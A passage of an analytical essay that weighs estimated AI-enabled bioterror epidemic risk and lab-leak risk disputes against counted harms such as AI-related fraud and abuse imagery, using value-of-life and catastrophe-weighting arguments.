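A fairer comparison is to ask how likely a Covid-sized pandemic would be under Righetti's assumptions. A lognormal curve with Righetti's range of deaths, 100,000 to 10 million, gives an epidemic a chance of less than 1% of killing more than 30 million people. AI would then raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about 0.007 points, roughly a fifteenth of Greenblatt's 0.1. The largest disagreement between them is therefore about how deadly an epidemic would be, and it persists even though both consider AI that helps people make known viruses. (Righetti's virus-discovery scenario raises the total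 from 14,000 to about 50,000 deaths a year, but Greenblatt treats AI that can help develop new weapons as a separate and greater danger.)

Their totals are closer than they look, because Greenblatt's 100,000 is an average and Righetti's 12,000 is the difference between two medians. The rough conversion in the previous section gave a mean increase of about 50,000 for Righetti, which reduces the gap from a factor of eight to two. The gap narrows partly because Righetti's simulation has a long upper tail, which makes up for its lower death toll per epidemic.

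Greenblatt's figure also depends on how well companies protect closed models. If attackers got past their safeguards often enough to do a quarter of the harm with closed models, publishing the weights would add 75,000 deaths a year instead of 100,000.

| Where the estimates differ | Source of the difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti counts attacks by individuals and very small groups. Parry and colleagues count any human-caused outbreak, including laboratory accidents. | Definition | May explain why the baseline is 0.15% in one and 0.3% in the other |
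| An epidemic kills 2.5 million on average for Righetti and 30 million in Greenblatt's example. | Severity: partly the choice of example, partly real disagreement | Twelvefold in deaths per epidemic |
| Righetti compares AI help with no such help, and Greenblatt compares open weights with well-protected closed models. | Counterfactual | Small if the protection works, larger if it fails |
| Righetti subtracts medians, and Greenblatt gives an average. | Median against mean | About fourfold |
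| Forecasters answering the same question in the later survey gave 0.005% or less in the lowest quarter and 1% or more in the highest. | Real disagreement | At least 200-fold |

The last row matters most. Agreeing on what to measure can narrow the other differences, but forecasters who answered the same question still differed more than the published totals do.

### How one formula gave answers 40 million times apart

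Virologists had a similar argument a decade earlier. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses more contagious or more deadly in mammals. Supporters of the research thought it would help the world prepare for pandemics, while critics feared that a laboratory worker might catch an altered virus and start a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger from one laboratory in one year by multiplying three numbers:

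expected deaths = chance of a worker's infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the resulting pandemic

American records showed four infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Earlier models put the chance that such an infection would spread worldwide at 5% to 60%. Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded from these figures that each laboratory-year carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the possible toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion deaths, which gives between 2,000 and 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

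Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, started from the same records. In January 2015, he concluded in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
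| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | at most 3 in 100 billion |

The estimates in the first row differ by a factor of 2,000 and those in the second by a factor of 20,000, for a combined factor of 40 million. Fouchier reached the lower infection rate by noting that none of the four recorded infections involved a virus, then dividing by ten for his laboratory's extra precautions, by about three for vaccination and by five for prompt drug treatment. He divided the chance of spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the viruses had adapted to ferrets instead of people.

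Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that Fouchier's factors of ten for extra precautions and 100 for quarantine were arbitrary. They also accused him of double counting, since many workers in the accident records already had vaccines and drugs. They thought a factor of five to eight was more realistic than 100 for the effect of vaccines and drugs on contagiousness, and then only if somebody noticed the exposure in time.

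They also objected to Fouchier's statistics. He treated zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as showing a rate below 1 in 2,044. By a standard rule, when an event has not happened in n years, the 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate runs from zero to about 3 ÷ n. Here the upper limit is 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% he was trying to replace. The true limit is higher still, because many of those laboratory-years did not involve viruses.

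Multiplying the protection from several safeguards can also understate risk when one failure can defeat more than one of them. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), cites a study that put the chance of an escape going unnoticed at 5% to 15%. If nobody notices 5% of infections, quarantine can reduce the spread by a factor of 20 at most, however well it works for the other 95%. Prompt drug treatment fails in the same cases. Bioterrorism estimates that multiply safeguards can be too low for the same reason, if an attacker who gets past one safeguard is more likely than other attackers to get past the next.

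Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument but used a 10% chance of worldwide spread and a pandemic that kills 140 million people. The result is:

0.000001 × 0.1 × 140,000,000 = 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year

So even an infection rate 2,000 times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby used does not on its own make the danger negligible. Fouchier's conclusion also depends on his very low estimate of the chance of spread, for which he had the least direct evidence.

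Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses. They acknowledged that many of these experiments took place in laboratories with better protection than those in the records, and that an altered virus might kill fewer than 1% of the people it infected. But Fouchier's figure is harder to believe, because the chance that some part of his model is wrong is far greater than 3 in 100 billion. If the safeguards have even a one in a thousand chance of failing together, and the risk is then 0.01% a year, the overall risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his upper figure.

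More data would not have settled the whole dispute, because, as Rozell notes, the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier dismissed recent mistakes at American government laboratories because they involved other facilities or caused no infection, while his critics saw them as proof that safety procedures fail. The estimates also used different units, some per laboratory and some per worker. Fouchier told a 2014 meeting that he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Rozell doubted that a formal risk assessment would produce a consensus, but thought it could at least give the two sides a shared framework.

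### What a forecasting record can show

Superforecasters build their records on questions whose outcomes soon become known. The usual measure of their accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The score works well for ordinary questions but hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If no epidemic occurs, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and one of 0.005% scores almost exactly zero. If one does occur, they score 0.994 and 0.9999. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 60 on every such question and still have an excellent record.

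Testing forecasts of small probabilities takes many questions. If a forecaster correctly gives 0.3% to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about three should happen. But there is a 20% chance that at most one will, which is also the typical result when the true probability is 0.1%. Passing such a test would show skill with rare events in general, but that skill might not carry over to engineered epidemics.

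Waiting for an epidemic would be a slow way to test the estimates, and the historical record can't decide between them. Terrorists caused no epidemic in the 50 years from 1970 to 2019. By the 3 ÷ n rule, that record is compatible with a yearly chance of up to 6% (3 ÷ 50), which is higher than every central estimate in this debate.

In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years. Whether or not an attack followed, a single outcome could not show whether 50% was right. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, both groups thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Their agreement doesn't show how accurate they are on such questions.

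Forecasters' records are more useful for the steps that lead up to an attack. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the median superforecaster predicted that 8% of novices would succeed without LLMs and 16% with them, and the median virologist predicted 30% and 40%. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without LLMs and 5.2% with them. The superforecasters came closest, but Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, not far below the whole panel's 0.3%, so skill at predicting the trial did little to settle the larger disagreement.

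The two surveys also erred in opposite directions. The first panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and the second expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Forecasters may have underestimated how soon models would have the knowledge and overestimated people's ability to use it. Correcting only the first error would overstate the danger, and correcting only the second would understate it.

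Some of the forecasters' predictions can be checked soon. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with LLMs to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

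## Putting epidemics and routine harms on one scale

There are no deliberate epidemics to count, but police forces and charities count fraud and abuse imagery every year. Their totals are much more reliable than any estimate of epidemic risk. However, they are a poor guide to how much open-weight AI has added to these harms, because victims seldom know what software a criminal used.

### What the official counts link to AI

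Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this, and fake cryptocurrency investments alone for $7.2 billion. For the first time, the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

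The $893 million may understate or overstate the losses AI has added. Investment scams with a reported link to AI cost $632 million, while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion. The FBI takes the gap as proof that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the same gap would appear if most of these scams didn't use AI. On the other hand, a scam that used AI might have worked without it. Reported losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, before most people had heard of chatbots.

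Many victims never report their losses. Allowing for this, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI figure is probably just the FBI's scaled up for under-reporting, in which case it is not independent evidence of AI's share.

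Nobody knows how much of this fraud depends on open weights, and the share could be anything from almost none to almost all. The complaints describe cloned voices, fake profiles and machine-written conversations, which criminals can produce with either open or closed models.

Other cybercrime is even harder to attribute to AI. Victims of ransomware, software that locks a computer until its owner pays, reported only $32 million in losses. The FBI calls this total artificially low because it normally excludes lost business and repairs, and some victims report no amount. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none of those included a loss, but victims can't see whether the attacker used a chatbot.

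Models of cyberattacks give a different impression. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the expected yearly damage from seven of them. They cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They advise against basing decisions on their own exact numbers. Because they infer AI's effect from benchmark scores, their method can't separate the harm done with an open model from the harm done with a closed one that scores the same.

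The best counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to get it taken down. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. About two thirds of the AI-generated videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

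These figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that it then rose from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026. Analysts can count only the images they find, so these swings may partly reflect where they looked.

AI still accounts for a small part of all abuse imagery. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* records 317,101 new images and videos added that year to its list of digital fingerprints, which websites use to recognise known material. If all the AI-generated items were on that list, they made up about 2.5% of the additions.

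Open weights are much more strongly linked to AI-generated child sexual abuse material than to fraud. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the release of open-source image generators in 2021 and 2022 as a step change that allowed people without technical expertise to misuse the technology. In 2023 Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, said he believed the material its analysts had seen came from open-source software that offenders ran and modified on their own computers (CARE, *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles*, 2023).

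More recently, offenders have traded small add-on files that adapt an image generator to their purposes. Analysts found 202 of these files on one dark web forum in December 2025, including some trained on images of known victims, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Running such a file at home requires the underlying model's weights. But offenders also use commercial apps and chatbots, so the share of the imagery that depends on open weights is uncertain, though probably large.

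Faked sexual images of adults, made without their consent, seem to have no comparable official count. The nearest figures are the FBI's 1,764 AI-related complaints of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking, but both categories cover much else.

Most of this imagery comes from image and video generators, while epidemic risk comes mainly from language models and specialised biological tools. Withholding a new language model's weights would do little to reduce the supply of abuse images, so a developer deciding whether to release them shouldn't count all of this harm against release.

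### The value of a statistical life

Comparing stolen money with deaths requires a price for reducing the risk of death. Economists usually estimate this from what people pay for safer products, the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs, or surveys. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $8.75 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $8.75 million. This figure applies to small reductions in risk for many people, few of whom would accept $8.75 million in exchange for certain death.

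Righetti uses this figure, and Greenblatt uses a range of $1 million to $10 million per death, which he considers reasonable after accounting for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. At those values, the 100,000 added deaths he estimates would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year.

Part of the difference comes from whose lives are at risk. People with higher incomes can pay more for safety, and values near $9 million come from rich countries such as the United States. Most victims of a worldwide epidemic would live in poorer countries. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, so a value proportional to income would be about $1.5 million for the average person, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. Many people think it is wrong to count a poor person's death for less, and using one value for everyone avoids this.

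A value derived from tiny risks may also seem unsuited to a catastrophe. At $8.75 million each, 2.5 million deaths cost about $22 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's annual output. The 30 million deaths that Greenblatt attributes to Covid-19 would cost over $260 trillion, which is more than twice that output and more than anyone could pay.

But people decide on prevention before anyone has died, when each person still faces only a small risk. With a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million, the average person has about a 3 in a million chance of dying in one each year. At $8.75 million per life, removing that risk is worth about $28 to them. The method was designed for small risks like this, and multiplying $28 by the world's population gives the same total as multiplying the expected deaths by $8.75 million.

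The $28 covers only what people would pay to protect themselves. An epidemic that overwhelms hospitals and governments does more damage than the same number of deaths spread over a century, so the standard value probably understates its cost. Lost economic output alone would not change the total much, since Glennerster and colleagues put it at about a fifth of the value of the lives lost in natural pandemics. Social breakdown is harder to value in dollars. Whether to give catastrophes extra weight on moral grounds, as some people would, is a separate question.

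### Equal yearly costs

Righetti's average epidemic costs:

2,500,000 × $8.75 million ≈ $21.9 trillion

A routine loss of $20 billion a year, slightly less than the FBI's total, therefore has the same expected cost as an epidemic with a yearly chance of:

$20 billion ÷ $21.9 trillion ≈ 0.09%

At that rate, an epidemic would occur about once every 1,100 years. Righetti already estimates a higher rate, 0.15% a year, for a world without the AI capabilities in question.

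The next table repeats the calculation for other routine losses. The $300 billion in the last row is an illustrative figure chosen to fit the estimate of "hundreds of billions" that Murray and colleagues cite.

| Routine loss per year | Amount | Equivalent yearly chance of an epidemic, at $8.75 million a life | The same, at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related crime reported to the FBI | $0.9 billion | 0.004% | 0.04% |
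| AI-enabled fraud, adjusted for under-reporting | $6.3 billion | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| All internet crime reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 0.10% | 0.84% |
| All US internet crime, adjusted for under-reporting | $148 billion | 0.68% | 5.9% |
| Cybercrime worldwide, illustration | $300 billion | 1.4% | 12% |

In Righetti's scenario, AI that helps with laboratory work and planning raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, the expected cost of that increase exceeds any of the American losses in the table. At $1 million a life, it is still slightly more than the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI, but much less than that total after adjusting for under-reporting.

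These comparisons understate the relative size of the routine harms, because they count only crimes against Americans but deaths worldwide. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if an epidemic killed at the same rate everywhere, about 104,000 of the 2.5 million dead would be American, at a cost of about $0.9 trillion. A routine loss of $20 billion a year would then equal the expected annual cost of an epidemic with a 2.2% yearly chance, instead of 0.09%. That is about twice the 1.05% in Righetti's scenario, so an American official who counted only American losses could reasonably rank internet crime as the larger problem.

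Using worldwide figures on both sides is fairer, provided the comparison covers only what AI adds. If cybercrime costs $300 billion a year and AI is involved in 4% of it, as in the FBI's complaints, the AI-related part is about $13 billion. The added danger of an epidemic costs:

0.009 × $21.9 trillion ≈ $197 billion a year

On these assumptions, the epidemic risk is about 15 times as costly as AI-related cybercrime. The $13 billion cybercrime estimate is rough because it comes from applying an American share to a guess at the worldwide total and counting every AI-related loss as caused by AI. Neither estimate isolates the effect of publishing model weights.

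### Harms that money measures badly

Financial losses understate the harm done by many of the crimes in these counts. People aged 60 and over reported losing $38,500 each on average, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000, which a retired person may be unable to earn back. The FBI also notes that criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficking victims to run many of the cryptocurrency scams, and the $7.2 billion does not include the harm of this forced labour.

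Financial losses hardly measure the harm of sexual abuse. The FBI recorded 214 AI-related complaints involving crimes against children, with reported losses of $9,866, or $46 per complaint. Losses can be a badly misleading measure of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of someone. People under 20 made 11,316 complaints and lost $1.3 million, while people aged 60 and over made 6,121 complaints and lost $14.9 million. Teenagers have less money to take, so losses make the harm to the older group look more than 11 times as large, although that group made only about half as many complaints.

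An analyst could measure these harms by the compensation courts award, or by the years of good health victims lose. Either method needs the number of victims, but the IWF counts images and videos. One child may appear in hundreds of files, and a single file may show several children or a child who doesn't exist.

Another approach is to calculate how high the price per case would have to be for the two harms to cost the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI-generated imagery seriously harms 100,000 children a year. Its cost would equal the $197 billion from the added epidemic risk if preventing each case were worth about $2 million. Some people would consider that price too high and others too low, but they would know what they disagreed about. If the number of children were 10,000, the price would have to be about $20 million each.

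### Why experience favours the routine harm

People who judge by experience will usually rank internet crime as the greater danger. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is 1.05%, about 90% of decades (0.9895¹⁰) will pass without one. In such a decade, Americans would report about $209 billion in losses from internet crime at the 2025 rate. Averaged over all decades, however, deliberate epidemics would cost about $2.3 trillion per decade, 11 times as much as the reported crime.

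Most officials don't work long enough for experience to correct this impression. An official who worked for 40 years would have a 66% chance of retiring without seeing a deliberate epidemic. The chance of seeing one would pass 50% only after about 66 years.

Officials who fight routine crime can also point to results. The FBI credits one programme against cryptocurrency scams with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. At $8.75 million a life, lowering the chance of an epidemic by 0.0023 percentage points for one year would be worth as much. But nobody could observe that change, so the official responsible would find it hard to defend the budget.

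### The case for putting routine harms first

There are still good reasons to deal with routine harms first. They are certain to occur, and they fall on particular people who can be found and helped. British authorities arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse and protect more than 1,200 children, according to a National Crime Agency official quoted by the IWF. Most of those cases probably don't involve AI, but they give an idea of what more police funding could achieve now. The same money spent on preventing an epidemic might achieve nothing if the danger is smaller than estimated.

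The next dollar may also be better spent on a problem that ranks lower by expected cost, if the methods for reducing that problem are cheap and known to work.

The estimate of epidemic risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and an error that large can change which danger ranks as costlier. The next table varies Righetti's estimate of a 0.9 percentage point increase and compares the resulting cost with the $13 billion for AI-related cybercrime. The name in brackets is the costlier danger.

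| If Righetti's increase is | Rise in yearly chance | Cost per year at $8.75 million a life | Cost per year at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 9 points | $2.0 trillion (epidemic) | $225 billion (epidemic) |
| Correct | 0.9 points | $197 billion (epidemic) | $23 billion (epidemic) |
| Ten times too high | 0.09 points | $20 billion (epidemic) | $2.3 billion (cybercrime) |
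| A hundred times too high | 0.009 points | $2.0 billion (cybercrime) | $0.2 billion (cybercrime) |

At $8.75 million a life, the ranking reverses if the estimated increase is more than about 15 times too high. At $1 million a life, an overestimate of less than a factor of two is enough to reverse it. Informed people disagree by this much. Combined with Righetti's death toll, the lowest quarter of the forecasts Parry and colleagues collected imply a cost of at most $1.1 billion a year, which would make AI-related cybercrime the larger danger. The highest quarter imply at least $219 billion a year.

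AI's share of cybercrime is uncertain too. If victims usually fail to notice AI, and it were involved in 30% of losses instead of 4%, the $13 billion would become $90 billion. The ranking would then reverse if Righetti's estimate were only about twice the true figure. Better evidence on how criminals use AI could therefore change the comparison as much as better evidence on epidemics, and would be much easier to collect.

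Doubting the epidemic estimate is not by itself enough to put routine harms first. Take someone who thinks the estimate is either correct or a hundred times too high, and who values a life at $8.75 million. If they give the correct value a 10% chance, the average cost is:

0.1 × $197 billion + 0.9 × $2.0 billion ≈ $21 billion a year

This is still more than the $13 billion for AI-related cybercrime. Someone would have to be about 94% sure that the bioattack estimate was a hundred times too high before they would expect cybercrime to cost more.

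## Whether a small chance of millions of deaths should count at its expected value

Comparing epidemics with cybercrime by expected cost treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equivalent to 10,000 certain deaths. Many people reject this, some because they think a catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, and others because they think a remote possibility should count for less than a certain loss. Either view could change how much a society should give up to avoid an epidemic.

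### The argument for expected value

The argument has three premises:

- Each death counts equally, however many other people die at the same time.
- The probabilities are uncertain but good enough to use.
- Other things being equal, the right choice is the one with the fewest expected deaths.

If all three are true, a 1% yearly chance of 1.4 million deaths deserves the same effort as a certain loss of 14,000 lives a year. Looking at each person's own risk makes this conclusion more persuasive. Suppose that either danger is equally likely to kill any of the world's 8 billion people. A person's yearly chance of dying is then:

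certain loss: 14,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1.75 in a million

1% chance of 1.4 million deaths: 0.01 × 1.4 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.75 in a million

If a rare disaster and a routine harm cause the same number of deaths on average, someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer one to the other. A government that paid more per expected death to prevent the rare disaster would leave its citizens at greater risk of dying than if it had spent the money where it saved the most lives on average.

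The rule also limits how much to spend. Ayres and Sandilya (1986) showed in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* that the most a society should sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe falls in proportion to its probability. If a catastrophe becomes ten times less likely, the maximum sacrifice is ten times smaller, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

The premise about probabilities is open to doubt because informed forecasters' estimates differ at least 200-fold. A cautious planner might use the pessimistic end of the range instead of the average. In Righetti's scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning, the pessimistic end is a 12.75% yearly chance of an epidemic, about five times the mean. But the planner would then have to be equally pessimistic about the harm from withholding a model, such as lost medical research. Using averages for both avoids favouring either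 side.

### Is a death worse when many people die together?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three dangers, each with 200 expected deaths: a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400, and a certain loss of 200. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, report that he would give priority to the danger that could kill 200 million. That is about two thirds of the American population, and he thinks the harm to society from losing so many people would be much more than a million times the harm from losing 200.

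This is a good reason to count more than deaths, but it doesn't require giving up expected value. If an epidemic that killed 1.4 million people also did indirect damage as bad as another 700,000 deaths, the expected harm from a 1% chance of it would be equivalent to 0.01 × 2.1 million = 21,000 deaths instead of 14,000. The right adjustment for indirect damage is unknown. It is probably modest for epidemics of the size Righetti expects, since Covid-19 killed about 30 million people by Greenblatt's figure without causing governments around the world to collapse. It could be very large for an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity.

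Dying together can also be better than dying separately. Rheinberger and Treich cite an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly on some combination of four planes, one of which has an unknown defect. Each person has the same chance of survival whether or not they fly together, but if they all take the same plane, nobody is left to grieve for the others. By contrast, the American president and vice president travel separately so that one of them would survive to govern.

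Ralph Keeney found a more general conflict, between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risks fairly, in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). A case with two people shows how it works. In one situation, the first person is certain to die and the second is safe. In the other, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both, but the equal risks seem fairer. They also bring a 25% chance that both people die and a 25% chance that neither does. If D(n) is how bad it is for n people to die, preferring the equal risks means that:

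0.25 × D(0) + 0.5 × D(1) + 0.25 × D(2) < D(1)

This simplifies to D(2) − D(1) < D(1) − D(0), so the second death must add less harm than the first. Someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes believes the second death adds more.

Keeney's result assumes that people's risks are independent, which they are not in an epidemic. If a coin toss decided which of the two people died, they would face equal risks but could not both die. Still, fairness is a reason to care about routine harms, because they fall on particular people, while an epidemic exposes nearly everyone to some risk.

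### What people prefer when asked

Most people in surveys don't favour giving catastrophes extra weight. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show what they call catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the riskier option when expected deaths are equal. Three show the reverse and three are mixed.

In one study, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said the single accident was worse, and 67% said the separate accidents were.

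Fairness seems to explain some of these answers. In another study, 53 people imagined having enough serum either to reduce the risk of death from 15% to 10% for all 100 islanders, or to reduce it from 15% to 5% for only half of them. Both options lead to 10 expected deaths, but treating everyone makes very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely. All but one person chose to treat everyone, and nearly everyone thought this was fairer.

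The answers also depend on the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to an epidemic, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, but only 22% did when the same options were described by how many would die. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues found that most people would rather sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 than expose all 100 to independent 1% risks of death, but a later study found the opposite. A survey about nuclear power also found an aversion to catastrophe, perhaps because people especially dread nuclear accidents.

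These surveys are weak evidence about how to treat an epidemic that could kill millions, because their questions were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 people. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss "psychophysical numbing", people's inability to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. Finding a million deaths hardly more upsetting than 100,000 is not a good reason to value the other 900,000 lives less.

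A rule that gives catastrophes extra weight also has an awkward consequence, because it makes the value of preventing one death depend on how many other people die. Suppose the badness of d deaths is d^1.2. One more death then counts about four times as much in a year when a million people have died as in a year when only a thousand have. A safety measure that saves one driver would become more valuable because of an epidemic on another continent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this by giving each death the same value.

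### Aversion to risk and to ruin

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), disputes that a rational person must go by the average. In her theory, people may reasonably care more about how things turn out if they go badly. They start from the worst outcome and add the value of each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². They would then count a 1% chance of 1.4 million deaths as:

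1,400,000 − 0.99² × 1,400,000 ≈ 27,900 deaths

A certain loss of 14,000 still counts as 14,000, so the rare disaster now looks about twice as bad. A function that reflects more caution would increase the difference, and the theory does not determine how cautious a person should be.

This extra weight is harder to justify when choosing for other people. Each person has the same 1.75 in a million chance of dying from either danger, so even someone very cautious about their own life has no reason to prefer one to the other. The extra weight appears only when a planner applies that caution to the total number of deaths.

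In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues make the different argument that cost-benefit analysis fails for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves it unable to recover. A gambler can average wins and losses over many bets only if no loss ends the game. A 0.1% yearly chance of ruin becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. They would therefore avoid activities that carry even a small risk of worldwide ruin, but assess local dangers by ordinary methods.

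An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be a terrible loss but not ruin in this sense, because humanity has recovered from much worse. The argument therefore applies only to the most extreme outcomes, and even there it is difficult to use as a rule if every option carries some chance of ruin. Publishing a model's weights might help someone make an extinction-level virus, but withholding them might slow down the research that would stop one. To decide which risk is larger, a planner would have to estimate the probabilities that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

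### When the expected loss is infinite

Economists had a related dispute about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem, according to which an expected loss can grow without limit. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The poorer a society becomes, the more each further loss hurts. In a formula that economists often use, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
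2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, so analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data.
3. This uncertainty makes the tail heavier. A bell curve of known width has a thin tail, but averaging over many possible widths produces a curve with a heavy one.
4. Far enough into that tail, the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the total never settles on a finite number.

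Nordhaus (2010) replied with a simpler version in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. In one of his examples, each tenfold fall in consumption is about 100 times less likely than the one before and does about 316 times as much harm, so each step adds about three times as much expected harm as the last and the total is infinite. In another, each step is 316 times less likely and does 32 times as much harm, so it adds only a tenth as much as the last and the total is finite. A heavy tail therefore makes the expected harm infinite only if it is heavy enough relative to how quickly the harm grows.

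Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, a society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He found that the distribution of past economic collapses did not have a heavy enough tail to produce an infinite expected loss.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), his response to an earlier version of these objections, Weitzman pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of formula in his climate models. If Weitzman's results depend on an arbitrary choice about extreme losses, Nordhaus's might too. Weitzman had already accepted that setting a minimum level of consumption would remove the infinity. He based the minimum on how much people would pay to avoid death. It is about 1% of today's consumption if people value survival at 100 times their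 consumption, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. The expected loss is then finite, but it still depends on a number nobody knows well.

Capping an epidemic's death toll causes the same difficulty. The table uses the earlier Pareto example, with an exponent of 0.5, and a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic.

| Largest epidemic considered | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Cost a year at $8.75 million a life |
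|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million deaths | 1.0 million | 10,500 | $92 billion |
| 1 billion deaths | 3.2 million | 33,000 | $290 billion |
| 8 billion deaths | 8.9 million | 94,000 | $820 billion |

A measure that eliminated the danger for $500 billion a year would be worth its cost only if the analyst set the cap at about 3 billion deaths or higher. Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using the example of building codes in an earthquake zone. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then include those with a 0.1% chance, a 0.01% chance and so on. If the safe distance from the fault hardly changes, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it grows without limit, there is no best policy. The epidemic estimate lies between these cases. It stops growing once the cap reaches the world's population, but by then it is nine times as large as it was with a cap of 100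 million deaths.

The size of the worst outcome matters to a decision only if the decision can change the probability of that outcome. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid too large for any policy to stop, which has no bearing on which policy to choose. Similarly, deaths that terrorists could cause without a company's model are part of the baseline risk and are not a reason to withhold the model.

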